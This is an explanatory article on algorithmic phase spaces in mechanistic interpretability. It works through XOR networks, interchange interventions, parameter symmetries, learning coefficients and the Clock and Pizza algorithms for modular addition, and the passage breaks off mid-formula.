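# Algorithmic phase space: many parameter settings, one algorithm

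## What does it mean for many networks to run one algorithm?

An algorithmic phase space is the set of all internal settings with which a neural network could produce the same behaviour, divided into regions that correspond to different algorithms. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that aims, according to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), to reverse engineer what networks learn into "human-understandable algorithms and concepts". This can be difficult because a network may run more than one algorithm, and the same algorithm may take more than one form inside a network.

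A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers: weights, which multiply the values flowing through the formula, and biases, which shift them. During training, an optimisation program nudges these numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. A parameter setting is one complete set of values for these numbers. Developers can usually print out every number, but Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that this knowledge explains rather little. The numbers interact nonlinearly, so it is almost impossible to follow an input through them, and the abstract properties that many networks learn to represent do not correspond to individual parameters. Someone who wants to know how the network works usually wants a procedure with steps that a person can follow.

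### Three levels of description

The most detailed description of a network is its parameter setting, and the least detailed is its function, meaning its input-output behaviour regardless of what happens inside. The algorithm is between the two. It is a step-by-step procedure with named intermediate variables, stated at a chosen level of detail.

This division follows the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 proposed that any information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. A supermarket cash register illustrates them (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). At Marr's computational level, the register adds. At the algorithmic level, it might represent numbers in decimal, add the least significant digits first and carry whatever exceeds a single digit. It could also use binary or, in principle, Roman numerals. At the implementation level, the register is made of gears or silicon.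 Marr's labels cause some confusion because his "computational" level covers only the system's function, not how the system computes it.

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) place a neural network's weights, matrix multiplications and hardware at the implementation level. Researchers already have essentially complete formal knowledge of that level, but they don't know the algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that an explanation must match the network's steps as well as its outputs.

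*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a report on whether AI systems could be conscious, connects the levels through many-to-one maps. One map sends each implementation to the algorithm it runs, and another sends each algorithm to the function it computes. The report compares these maps to the way physicists describe a gas, where enormous numbers of molecular arrangements share one temperature and pressure. The coarse description omits the differences between the arrangements. Similarly, bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms for the same function, and each can run as Python on a laptop or as a person rearranging index cards.

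Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, had already described ordinary computer programs this way, and went further by defining an algorithm as the set of all programs that implement it. If a professor explains mergesort and each student codes it, they will write many different programs. Under Yanofsky's definition, mergesort is the set of all those programs and every other program that implements it. Applied to networks, this idea gives two kinds of set. A functional equivalence class contains all parameter settings that compute the same function, while an algorithm's implementation set contains all parameter settings that carry out that algorithm.

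It is easier to tell whether two settings compute the same function than whether they run the same algorithm. To compare functions, one chooses the inputs that matter, runs both networks on them and compares the outputs. Whether the algorithms are the same depends on which internal differences one ignores, and Yanofsky concedes that this "is really a subjective decision". One could count every program as its own algorithm, or count all programs with the same function as one algorithm, which would eliminate the middle level between programs and functions. He settles for relations that most people would accept, such as treating two programs as the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of two unrelated steps.

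### Two small networks for one task

XOR, or "exclusive or", illustrates the difference. It takes two bits, x and y, and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The task is small enough that researchers have enumerated candidate explanations for networks trained on it. A network with two hidden units can compute XOR. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's answer is 1 when its output is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

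Network A has

h1 = ReLU(x + y), h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1), output = h1 − 2h2.

Network B has

h1 = ReLU(x − y), h2 = ReLU(y − x), output = h1 + h2.

| x, y | A: h1 | A: h2 | A: output | B: h1 | B: h2 | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

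A and B give identical outputs on the four bit pairs, but their hidden units behave differently. In A, h1 is above zero exactly when x or y is 1, and h2 is above zero only when both are, so A computes "OR and not AND". In B, h1 detects "x and not y", h2 detects "y and not x", and the output combines them with an "or". These are two formulas for one truth table, and a programmer would probably call them two algorithms.

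The last row of the table shows why a claim that two networks have the same function must specify the inputs. XOR is defined only for bits, but both formulas also accept x = y = 0.5, where A outputs 1 and B outputs 0. Over the square of all inputs between 0 and 1, A outputs 1 wherever x + y lies between 0.5 and 1.5, which is three quarters of the area, and B outputs 1 only where x and y differ by more than 0.5, which is one quarter. B's quarter lies inside A's three quarters, so the networks disagree on half the square. A and B therefore belong to one functional equivalence class if the inputs are bits, but to two different classes if the inputs are real numbers.

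We can triple both weights into A's h1, along with its bias, which stays zero. Since ReLU(3x + 3y) equals 3·ReLU(x + y), the unit's value triples. Dividing its output weight by three cancels the change, and the output becomes h1/3 − 2h2. Three of the network's nine parameters now have new values, but the output is the same for every real input, and h1 still separates "at least one" from "none". It would be unreasonable to say that the algorithm had changed. Any positive number works in place of three, so A lies on a continuous curve of settings that all compute the same output in the same way.

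"The same behaviour" can therefore mean the same function on bits, in which case the set contains A, the tripled A and B. It can also mean the same algorithm, described as "OR and not AND", in which case the set contains A and the tripled A but not B.

### A term borrowed from physics

In physics, the phase space of a system is the space of all its possible states. Each point in the phase space of a gas specifies the position and momentum of every molecule, which takes six numbers per molecule. A phase, by contrast, is a qualitative form of matter, such as ice, liquid water or steam, and a phase diagram shows which form appears at each temperature and pressure. The term "algorithmic phase space" draws on both ideas.

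The phrase "algorithmic phase space" comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023). They trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and found at least two algorithms, which they named the Clock and the Pizza. They then varied the networks' width and what they call the attention rate, which controls how much a network relies on attention. Attention is the mechanism that lets a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, combine information from different parts of its input. When they plotted each training run as a point on a chart, the Clock and Pizza runs occupied different areas with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Every run on the chart got all of its held-out sums right, so accuracy did not distinguish the two areas. Zhong and colleagues concluded that interpretability should try to characterise "algorithmic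 phase spaces, not just single algorithmic solutions".

Their chart is what physicists would call a phase diagram. Its axes are conditions under which a network forms, much like temperature and pressure. A point on the chart does not fix the network's parameters, and networks of different widths do not even have the same number of them. *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* (2023) contains a similar chart for networks that compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a list of numbers. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, generated them, and they fell into three algorithms. The chart's axes are the training step and β, a setting that governs the generation. The boundaries between algorithms are hand-picked, so drawing this chart involved deciding where one phase stops.

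In its wider sense, the term is closer to a physicist's phase space. A point is one complete parameter setting, the space contains every setting that produces a given program behaviour, and a phase is a region of that space in which the settings carry out the same algorithm. The closest idea in the older literature is Yanofsky's sets of programs. One can then ask how large the regions are, whether they touch, and whether a path connects them without changing the behaviour. A chart of training set-ups instead shows which region training tends to end up in.

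Liu and Tegmark (2023), in *A Neural Scaling Law from Lottery Ticket Ensembling*, come close to mapping such a space. They trained a thousand networks to compute x², each with two hidden units and only seven parameters, and treated each trained network as a point in seven-dimensional space. The points formed six clusters. Swapping the two hidden units doesn't change the function, so clusters that differ only by such a swap count as one, which leaves four. Liu and Tegmark presume that each of the four corresponds to an algorithm, and the units' behavior gives this some support. In one cluster, both units operate on the curved middle part of their response function, where it resembles a parabola, while in another, one unit operates on the flat negative tail.

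The evidence is only suggestive. The clusters differ in the size of their error, so strictly speaking they are four different approximations to x² rather than four ways of computing the same function. They also show only where training ended. Settings between the clusters might work just as well but be hard for the optimiser to reach.

### How to tell which algorithm a network runs

A and B give the same outputs on bits, so any test that distinguishes them has to examine their internals. Researchers usually begin with a circuit, a part of the network's computational graph that they claim produces a given behaviour. A's graph consists of the two inputs, the two hidden units, the output and the connections between them. The circuit for XOR is the entire graph, but the path through h1 alone is enough for the narrower behaviour of answering correctly whenever the inputs are not both 1.

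One way to check such a claim is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to a reference value, and seeing what changes. With h2 set to zero, A's output is just h1, and its answers on the four bit pairs become 0, 1, 1, 1. This is OR, which is what should remain when "not AND" is removed. If h2 is instead set to its average over the four inputs, 0.25, the output is h1 − 0.5. Only the pair (1, 1) then rises above the threshold, so the network computes AND. This second result is fragile, since the outputs for two of the inputs are exactly 0.5. Still, two standard ways of removing the same unit give conflicting impressions of what the rest of the network does.

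An interchange intervention avoids made-up values. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces an internal value with the value the same component takes on another input, the source. The experimenter then makes the matching replacement in the candidate algorithm and checks whether its answer agrees with the network's. This requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. For A, the natural map translates h1 above zero as "OR is true" and h2 above zero as "AND is true".

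With (1, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, we can exchange h2. On the base, h1 is 2, h2 is 1, and the network's answer is 0. On the source, h2 is 0. Replacing the base's h2 with this value gives an output of 2 − 2·0 = 2, which is above 0.5, so the answer changes from 0 to 1. In the algorithm, OR keeps its base value, true, and AND takes its source value, false. "True and not false" is true, so the algorithm also predicts 1. The network and the algorithm agree even though no ordinary input produces this combination of internal values.

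Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such replacements after which the network's output matches the candidate algorithm's. A has two hidden units and sixteen combinations of base and source, which makes 32 interventions. The outputs match in all 32, so A's IIA is 100%. The tripled version of A also scores 100%.

The exchange above also refutes the alternative claim that A runs B's algorithm, with h1 standing for "x and not y" and h2 for "y and not x". Both variables would be false after the exchange, so the predicted output is 0, but the network outputs 1. Over all 32 interventions, the agreement falls to 20, or 62.5%, and 8 of those 20 exchange an input with itself, so they could not have failed. The test therefore distinguishes two algorithms that give the same outputs on all four bit pairs, at least with this simple way of matching units to variables.

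### Separate regions, or shared ones?

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no equivalence relation on programs captures what it means to be the same algorithm. Yanofsky's view of algorithms as sets of equivalent programs needs such a relation, which would place every working setting in exactly one region of the phase space. One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers. One version divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, while another repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are the same algorithm. But on a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer, with the numbers written as rows of tally marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions become one program. Blass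 and colleagues infer that a low-level program may not show which algorithm its author had in mind. They were not writing about neural networks, but a parameter setting is about as low-level as a program gets, and no author chose an algorithm for it to carry out.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, draws a more constructive conclusion from the same pair. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way of getting a remainder. The reverse fails, since a program can find remainders by some other method. So the programs that implement the subtraction version are a proper subset of those that implement the remainder version.

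The XOR networks are another example. When the inputs are bits, h1 in A equals the number of ones. A therefore also carries out a more specific algorithm, which counts the ones, checks separately whether there are two, and subtracts twice the result of the check from the count. Any network that does this also does "OR and not AND", since a count above zero is an OR. If we change h1 to ReLU(x + 2y) and the output to h1 − 3h2, h1 no longer counts the ones, but the network still answers XOR correctly and passes all 32 interventions for "OR and not AND". The new network is therefore in the implementation set for "OR and not AND" but not in the one for the counting algorithm, while A is in both.

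This kind of overlap is fairly harmless, because one description is a more detailed version of the other and both can be true of A. It would be far more troubling if the same network could be described equally well as "OR and not AND" and as B's "x and not y, or y and not x", with nothing inside it to distinguish between the two. Apart from such nesting, do algorithms divide a functional equivalence class into separate regions, or can a single parameter setting belong to several competing algorithms?

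## Why do so many parameter settings compute the same function?

Functional equivalence classes are large for two reasons. The first is symmetry. In every common architecture, some parameter changes cancel out exactly, whatever the input. The second is that some parameters, or combinations of them, have little or no effect on the output for the inputs that matter. Researchers call a direction in parameter space flat if moving along it doesn't change the loss, which measures how badly a network's outputs fit its examples. Continuous symmetries create flat directions, but there are many other flat directions, and moving along those can change which algorithm the network uses.

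### Exact symmetries

Renumbering a network's hidden units changes its parameter setting but not its function. If two units in a layer swap places, along with their biases and their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of m units has m! possible orders, which is 2 for the XOR networks above and about 10^1166 for a layer of 512 units. Each further hidden layer multiplies the total by the factorial of its number of units.

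Other symmetries depend on the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. Many older networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1 with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of a tanh unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit can be reversed independently, so a layer of m units has 2^m equivalent sign choices. Together with the reorderings, this gives a layer of 512 tanh units more than 10^1320 equivalent settings. ReLU units lack this sign symmetry but allow the positive rescaling that turned the XOR network A into its tripled version, which adds a continuous dimension to the class for each unit.

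These cases follow a common pattern, which the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes in general form. A change to the incoming weights gives a symmetry if the outgoing weights can undo its effect on the activation function's output. If there is no activation function between two layers, multiplying the incoming weights by any invertible matrix gives a symmetry, because the outgoing weights can be multiplied by the inverse.

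An attention head turns the vector for each token (a piece of text) into a query and a key, using two weight matrices, W_Q and W_K. Its score for a pair of tokens is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key, which depends on the matrices only through the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix g, we can replace W_Q with W_Q·g⁻¹ and W_K with W_K·gᵀ. The product becomes W_Q·g⁻¹·g·W_Kᵀ, where g⁻¹ and g cancel, leaving the scores unchanged. If queries and keys have 64 entries, g contains 64² = 4,096 freely adjustable numbers. The same kind of change works for the head's value and output matrices, which determine what information it copies and where that information goes. We can also reorder the heads in a layer, which gives 479,001,600 possible orders for 12 heads.

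Many current language models have less freedom than this because they use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. The change of basis must now leave the attention scores unchanged at every rotation. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) reports that this leaves one rotation and one rescaling for each pair of coordinates, so a head with 64 entries keeps 64 free numbers out of 4,096. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) explains that this restriction doesn't apply to the value and output matrices, because they act after the head has computed its attention scores. In some models, several query heads also share one key and value head, so the whole group must use matching transformations.

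Engineers already use the remaining symmetries. *GaugeQuant* (2026) rotates the value and output matrices to make a model easier to store with fewer bits per weight. It leaves the query and key matrices alone because rotary embeddings allow too few rotations there to help much.

A symmetry preserves the network's function but can change some measurements made inside the network. For example, the keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a cosine similarity, which measures how closely their directions match, of about 0.71. In a head without rotary embeddings, multiplying the second coordinate of every key by ten and dividing the second coordinate of every query by ten leaves all attention scores unchanged. But the keys become (1, 0) and (1, 10), and their similarity falls to about 0.10. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) finds a practical case of this in KeyDiff, a method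 that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff can discard different tokens under two parameter settings that compute the same function. The same problem affects any explanation of a head that relies on angles or distances between its keys.

### When are these the only symmetries?

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, Sussmann proved in 1992 that reorderings and sign reversals are the only symmetries, as long as the network is irreducible, meaning that no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) studies the reducible networks, which Sussmann's theorem doesn't cover. A network is reducible if a unit has no outgoing weight, if a unit has no incoming weight and so always outputs the same value, or if two units have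 the same incoming weights and bias, either exactly or with all signs reversed. When two units are identical, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as weights of 100 and −95.

An irreducible tanh network with m units has exactly m!·2^m equivalent settings, which are isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that the equivalent settings of a reducible network form a single connected set, because a spare unit can take over the role of another unit. First, we change the spare unit's incoming weight and bias to match the other unit's, which has no effect because the spare's outgoing weight is zero. Next, we gradually transfer the outgoing weight from the original to the copy, which has no effect because the two units are identical. Finally, we set the original's remaining weights to zero, and it becomes the new spare. Repeating these steps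 rearranges the whole layer without changing the function. If at least half of the units are redundant, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent settings.

A randomly chosen setting has zero probability of being reducible. But trained settings aren't random, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that training may favour reducible settings because they are simpler. Real networks may also be nearly reducible.

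ReLU networks are more complicated. With one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries for typical settings, but there are exceptions. Consider a ramp that is 0 for negative x, equals x between 0 and 1, and stays at 1 from then on. Both of these networks compute it exactly:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x)

Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors can't turn the first network into the second, because the first network's units are active to the right of their thresholds and the second's to the left. The two networks compute the same function only because the outgoing weights, 1 and −1, add up to zero. If the second weight were −0.9, reversing the units would leave a slope that the output bias couldn't remove.

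Deeper ReLU networks have more of these extra equivalences, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call hidden symmetries in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. They describe four sources. A unit may never activate, so small changes to its weights have no effect. Two units in neighbouring layers may never be active on the same input, so the weight between them has no effect. A later unit may erase distinctions that earlier layers made. Finally, a layer's outputs may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, which leaves the next layer's weights partly undetermined.

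Grigsby and colleagues proved that a substantial set of parameter settings has no hidden symmetries whenever no layer is narrower than the input. To estimate how common such settings are, they measured the functional dimension (the number of independent ways small parameter changes can alter the function) of 5,000 random settings for each architecture and counted how many reached the maximum. At depth 4, the share was 25% when the input and hidden layers had width 5, 48% for width 10 and 66% for width 15. At depth 6, the shares fell to 1%, 3% and 5%. These figures are for untrained networks and may be somewhat low because the method can underestimate functional dimension.

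*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) covers more architectures than earlier results. It shows that if the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units each, some region of parameter space has no symmetries besides reordering and rescaling. The maximum functional dimension is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the XOR architecture, this is 9 − 2 = 7.

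Unlike the networks covered by Sussmann's theorem, ReLU networks with no spare units can have hidden symmetries. Grillo and Montúfar show that whole regions of parameter space contain such networks, with hidden symmetries that are continuous. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) construct networks in which the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's parameters, up to reordering and rescaling, but the function of the whole network does not determine all the parameters in this way. Checking a network layer by layer can therefore miss other parameter settings that compute the same function.

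### Counting settings that nearly fit

Trained networks rarely reach the best possible loss exactly, so it is also useful to know how many settings come close. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this as a volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best. For small ε, it scales as

V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(k−1).

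The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and k is its multiplicity. Since ε is less than 1, a smaller λ means a larger volume. *Almost Bayesian* (2025), a paper on stochastic gradient descent, gives a local version that counts only the settings near a chosen one. The exponent in this version is the local learning coefficient.

An example with two parameters, each between −1 and 1, shows how much λ matters. If the loss is w1² + w2², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1 and k = 1. If the loss is (w1·w2)², the settings with loss below ε are those where |w1·w2| < s, with s = √ε.

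For each positive w1, the positive values of w2 that qualify run from 0 to s/w1, or to 1 if s/w1 is greater than 1. Integrating the lengths of these ranges over w1 gives an area of s + s·log(1/s) for one quarter of the square, so the whole area is 4s(1 + log(1/s)). Since s = √ε, this means λ = 1/2 and k = 2.

| ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for (w1·w2)² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0314 | 1.32 | 42 |
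| 0.0001 | 0.000314 | 0.224 | 714 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000314 | 0.0316 | about 10,000 |

Both models have two parameters, but far more settings nearly fit in the second, and its advantage grows as the standard gets stricter. This is partly because its perfect settings form a cross, the lines w1 = 0 and w2 = 0, while the first loss has only one perfect setting. But λ can be small even without a line of perfect settings. With one parameter, the losses w² and w⁴ are both zero only at w = 0, but w⁴ is flatter near that point, so its λ is 1/4 while that of w² is 1/2.

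For a model with d parameters, the learning coefficient λ is at most d/2, and w1² + w2² reaches that limit. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) explains that λ replaces the parameter count in Watanabe's formula for how well a model generalises to new data. Counting parameters therefore overstates the complexity of a network with many flat or nearly flat directions.

### Does training favour larger volumes?

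Bayesian learning favors regions with more volume. It starts with a probability distribution over settings. After n examples, it multiplies each setting's probability by e^(−nL), where L is the setting's average loss on those examples, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Settings whose loss exceeds the best by much more than 1/n lose nearly all of their probability, so a region retains roughly the volume of its settings with loss within ε = 1/n of the best. Watanabe's free energy formula gives a more precise result. The negative logarithm of a region's share before rescaling is approximately nL + λ·log n, where L is now the loss of the region's best setting.

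If two regions fit equally well and have λ = 1/2 and λ = 1, the first ends up with about √n times as much probability, ignoring multiplicity. After a million examples, this is a factor of 1,000. A region with a smaller λ can even have more probability than a more accurate one for a while. For example, if its loss is higher by 0.001 but its λ is lower by 10, the two main terms of the formula give it more probability until n reaches about 117,000.

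Gradient descent instead follows a single path downhill from its starting point. For the loss (w1·w2)², with very small steps, the difference w1² − w2² stays constant, so a run that starts at (0.9, 0.5) must end at about (0.75, 0). A run can reach the centre of the cross, where nearly perfect settings are most concentrated, only if w1 and w2 start out equal in size. Gegenfurtner and colleagues note that symmetries often create conserved quantities like this one, although some of the hidden symmetries they found do not.

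Training uses random batches of examples, and the resulting noise can push a network along a valley or out of a narrow one. It is therefore plausible that training also tends towards large volumes. But this depends on the optimiser, the starting point and the amount of noise, so the Bayesian formula can't establish it without evidence from actual training runs.

### How a program's structure affects its volume

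If two algorithms for the same function have different learning coefficients, Bayesian learning will eventually favour one of them. Murfet and Troiani (2025) investigate this for Turing machines in *Programs as Singularities*. A Turing machine's program is a table that specifies, for each combination of current state and tape symbol, which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move.

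Such tables are discrete, so Murfet and Troiani make them continuous by adding noise. They replace each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries, and a universal machine, which runs other machines' programs, samples from that distribution each time it consults the table. Ordinary programs are the points in this continuous space where every entry is certain, and those that give correct answers have the lowest possible loss. The shape of the loss around a program depends on which sampling errors change its answers.

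For each misreading i and input x, they count the ways a single occurrence of i can make the answer to x wrong. The curvature of their loss function for two misreadings i and j is proportional to the product of their counts, averaged over inputs, so it depends on the program's structure. Suppose a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles them with separate rules. A misreading in one set of rules can't affect the other group, so for two misreadings in different sets, at least one count is zero on every input. The block of curvatures for such pairs is therefore zero.

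Murfet and Troiani's main example is a machine that accepts strings of A's and B's containing at least one A. Its table has six rules and 30 possible misreadings, each of which gives one direction in parameter space. They run the machine for two steps on six short strings. For 24 of the misreadings, a single occurrence never changes an answer. Among the other six, two combinations cancel out, which leaves curvature in only 4 of the 30 directions. Like w⁴ in the earlier example, some of the other 26 have no curvature but aren't perfectly flat, because two misreadings that are harmless separately can cause an error together.

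Error correction has a similar effect. If a program tolerates any C misreadings from a chosen set of d, its learning coefficient within that set is at most d/(2(C + 1)). The 24 harmless misreadings have d = 24 and C = 1, so the bound is 6 instead of the usual 12. The September 2026 version of the paper limits this result to chosen sets of misreadings because a program can't correct an error in its last step. So the result doesn't show that error correction lowers the coefficient when every misreading is possible.

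The evidence that this geometry distinguishes algorithms is still thin. Murfet and Troiani describe a second machine for the same task, but they compare the two machines in only one direction, where the curvature is identical. They acknowledge that the geometry depends on the universal machine. A universal machine that used a lookup table to skip part of a computation would hide the structure of that part. Their extension to neural networks is a reasonable hypothesis, since changing a weight is also a small local change to a computation.

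### Estimates for language models

Researchers can't calculate the volume around a large network's parameters directly, so they estimate it by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) sets out the procedure for transformer language models. Starting from the trained setting w*, a sampler takes noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps it close to w*. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

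where n is the number of examples and β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. In a steep valley, the noise raises the loss a lot and the estimate is high. In a flat one, the samples can wander without much cost. Each direction with a loss like w² contributes 1/2 to the result, and each direction like w⁴ contributes 1/4, as the theory requires.

The estimate also depends on n, β and the strength of the penalty, so estimates for two models are comparable only if these choices match. *From Global to Local* (2025) provides a benchmark for checking absolute values, using networks whose coefficients are known exactly, but no exact formula seems to exist for transformer language models. Estimates for these models are best treated as relative measurements, for instance of whether a model's complexity rises or falls during training.

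Even an exact local learning coefficient wouldn't identify an algorithm, because two unrelated algorithms can happen to have the same one. Parameter settings related by a symmetry share the same coefficient, so if two settings have different coefficients, no symmetry connects them.

### Flat directions that change the algorithm

Reordering units changes only their labels, and rescaling them changes only the scale on which their activations are measured. A change of basis in an attention head expresses the same information in new coordinates. In each case, we can adjust the alignment map to match, and every intervention on the network then has the same result as before, so the algorithm is the same on almost any definition.

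Other flat directions require more care, especially when "the same function" means the same outputs on a limited set of inputs. XOR has only four inputs, which impose four conditions on the network's nine parameters. This generally leaves five free directions, and rescaling the two hidden units accounts for only two of them. One of the others changes the second unit of network A to

h2 = ReLU((1 + t)(x + y) − (1 + 2t)),

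where t can be zero or any positive number. On bits, h2 is still 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the network still computes "OR and not AND". Its outputs change only for inputs that aren't bits.

Language models also have directions in parameter space that are flat only for particular data. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) developed an automated search for parameter symmetries and found some in pretrained transformers. They also constructed symmetries that hold only for a finite batch of examples. A change that preserves a network's outputs on a batch may still alter how the network computes them.

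A larger XOR network shows how the algorithm can change. Give it four hidden units, with h1 and h2 taken from network A and h3 and h4 from network B, and let its output be

(1 − s)(h1 − 2h2) + s(h3 + h4).

As s moves from 0 to 1, the network follows a straight line through parameter space. A and B give identical outputs on bits, so the network's output for every bit pair stays the same along the line. Only A's units affect the output at s = 0, and only B's do at s = 1, so the line connects "OR and not AND" to "x and not y, or y and not x". Trained networks with different mechanisms can also have paths of low loss between them.

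Interchange interventions place a boundary at s = 0.5 on this line. If we exchange the values of h1 or h2, as in the earlier test of A, all 32 answers match A's algorithm when s is below 0.5. If we exchange h3 or h4 instead, all 32 match B's algorithm when s is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, neither algorithm passes every test. This boundary depends on counting an output as correct if it falls on the right side of the network's threshold. If the test required the exact outputs of A or B after each exchange, A's algorithm would pass only at s = 0 and B's only at s = 1, and every setting in between would need a description that includes both.

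## What did networks trained on modular addition appear to learn?

The XOR networks above were built by hand, so we can't use them to learn which algorithms training produces. The networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on modular addition are better evidence. These networks add two numbers, a and b, and find the remainder after dividing by a modulus p. For example, 8 + 6 = 2 when p = 12. Zhong and colleagues named two algorithms, the Clock, which was known from earlier work, and the Pizza, which was new.

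Such a network represents each number from 0 to p − 1 with a learned list of numbers, called an embedding. It uses the embeddings of a and b to compute a score, or logit, for every possible answer c, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

### The Clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) first described the Clock, which they called Fourier multiplication, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. When the modulus p is 12, the Clock computes 8 + 6 in three steps.

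1. Place both numbers on a circle. Each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The embeddings contain the coordinates of these points, (cos 240°, sin 240°) = (−0.5, −0.866) and (cos 180°, sin 180°) = (−1, 0).
2. Add the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Compare the result with the position of every possible answer by taking a dot product. The answer 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest logit, 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.866, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

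The network has only coordinates to work with, so it does the second step with two trigonometric identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

For 240° and 180°, these give (0.5, 0.866), which is the point at 60°.

A network can also arrange the numbers in a different order around the circle. If w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency, then consecutive numbers are k places apart. The Clock's logits are

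Q(Clock) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

With a single circle and a large p, the correct answer's logit is only slightly higher than the next highest. For p = 59, the two values are 1 and 0.994. Networks therefore use several circles with different frequencies and add up the logits. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. With frequencies 17, 3 and 44 and equal weights, the correct answer's logit is 3 and the next highest is 1.94.

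Nanda and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly. Their main network, an ordinary one-layer transformer with p = 113, used five frequencies. The Clock formula explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%.

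They also checked the hidden layer, where the Clock needs ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

The identities in the second step multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies each token's vector by an attention weight that also depends on the tokens. If the weights are fixed in advance, the head can only add the vectors in fixed proportions.

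### The Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers with p = 59. Model B had normal attention. Model A had constant attention, so its heads gave both tokens the same fixed weight on every input. Both trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Zhong and colleagues concluded that Model A runs the Pizza and Model B runs the Clock. (One sentence in their paper, at the start of the section on phase spaces, has these labels the wrong way round.)

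The Pizza starts with the same circle as the Clock but never multiplies the two inputs. For 8 + 6 with p = 12, it works like this:

1. Place 8 at 240° and 6 at 180°, as before.
2. Average the two points. This gives (−0.75, −0.433), a vector of length 0.866 that points at 210°, halfway between the two numbers.
3. Double the direction and keep the length. Twice 210° is 420°, or 60°, so the vector becomes (0.433, 0.75).
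4. Take the dot product with the position of every possible answer. The answer 2 gets 0.866, and 1 and 3 get 0.75.

The doubling is necessary because the average points at half the sum of the angles. It also gives the same result for pairs whose averages point in opposite directions but whose answers are the same. For example, 1 + 1 and 8 + 6 have the same answer, but their averages point at 30° and 210°. Doubling sends both directions to 60°. In general, all pairs with the same answer have averages on one line through the centre of the circle. The points closest to that line form two opposite slices of the disc, which explains the algorithm's name.

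The Pizza's logits are

Q(Pizza) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the length of the average, which shrinks as a and b get further apart on the circle. It multiplies the logits of all answers equally, so it doesn't change which answer has the highest logit unless it is zero. The two algorithms therefore compute nearly the same function if we compare only their predicted answers, but different functions if we also compare their logits.

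A layer of ReLU units can do the doubling approximately, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t,

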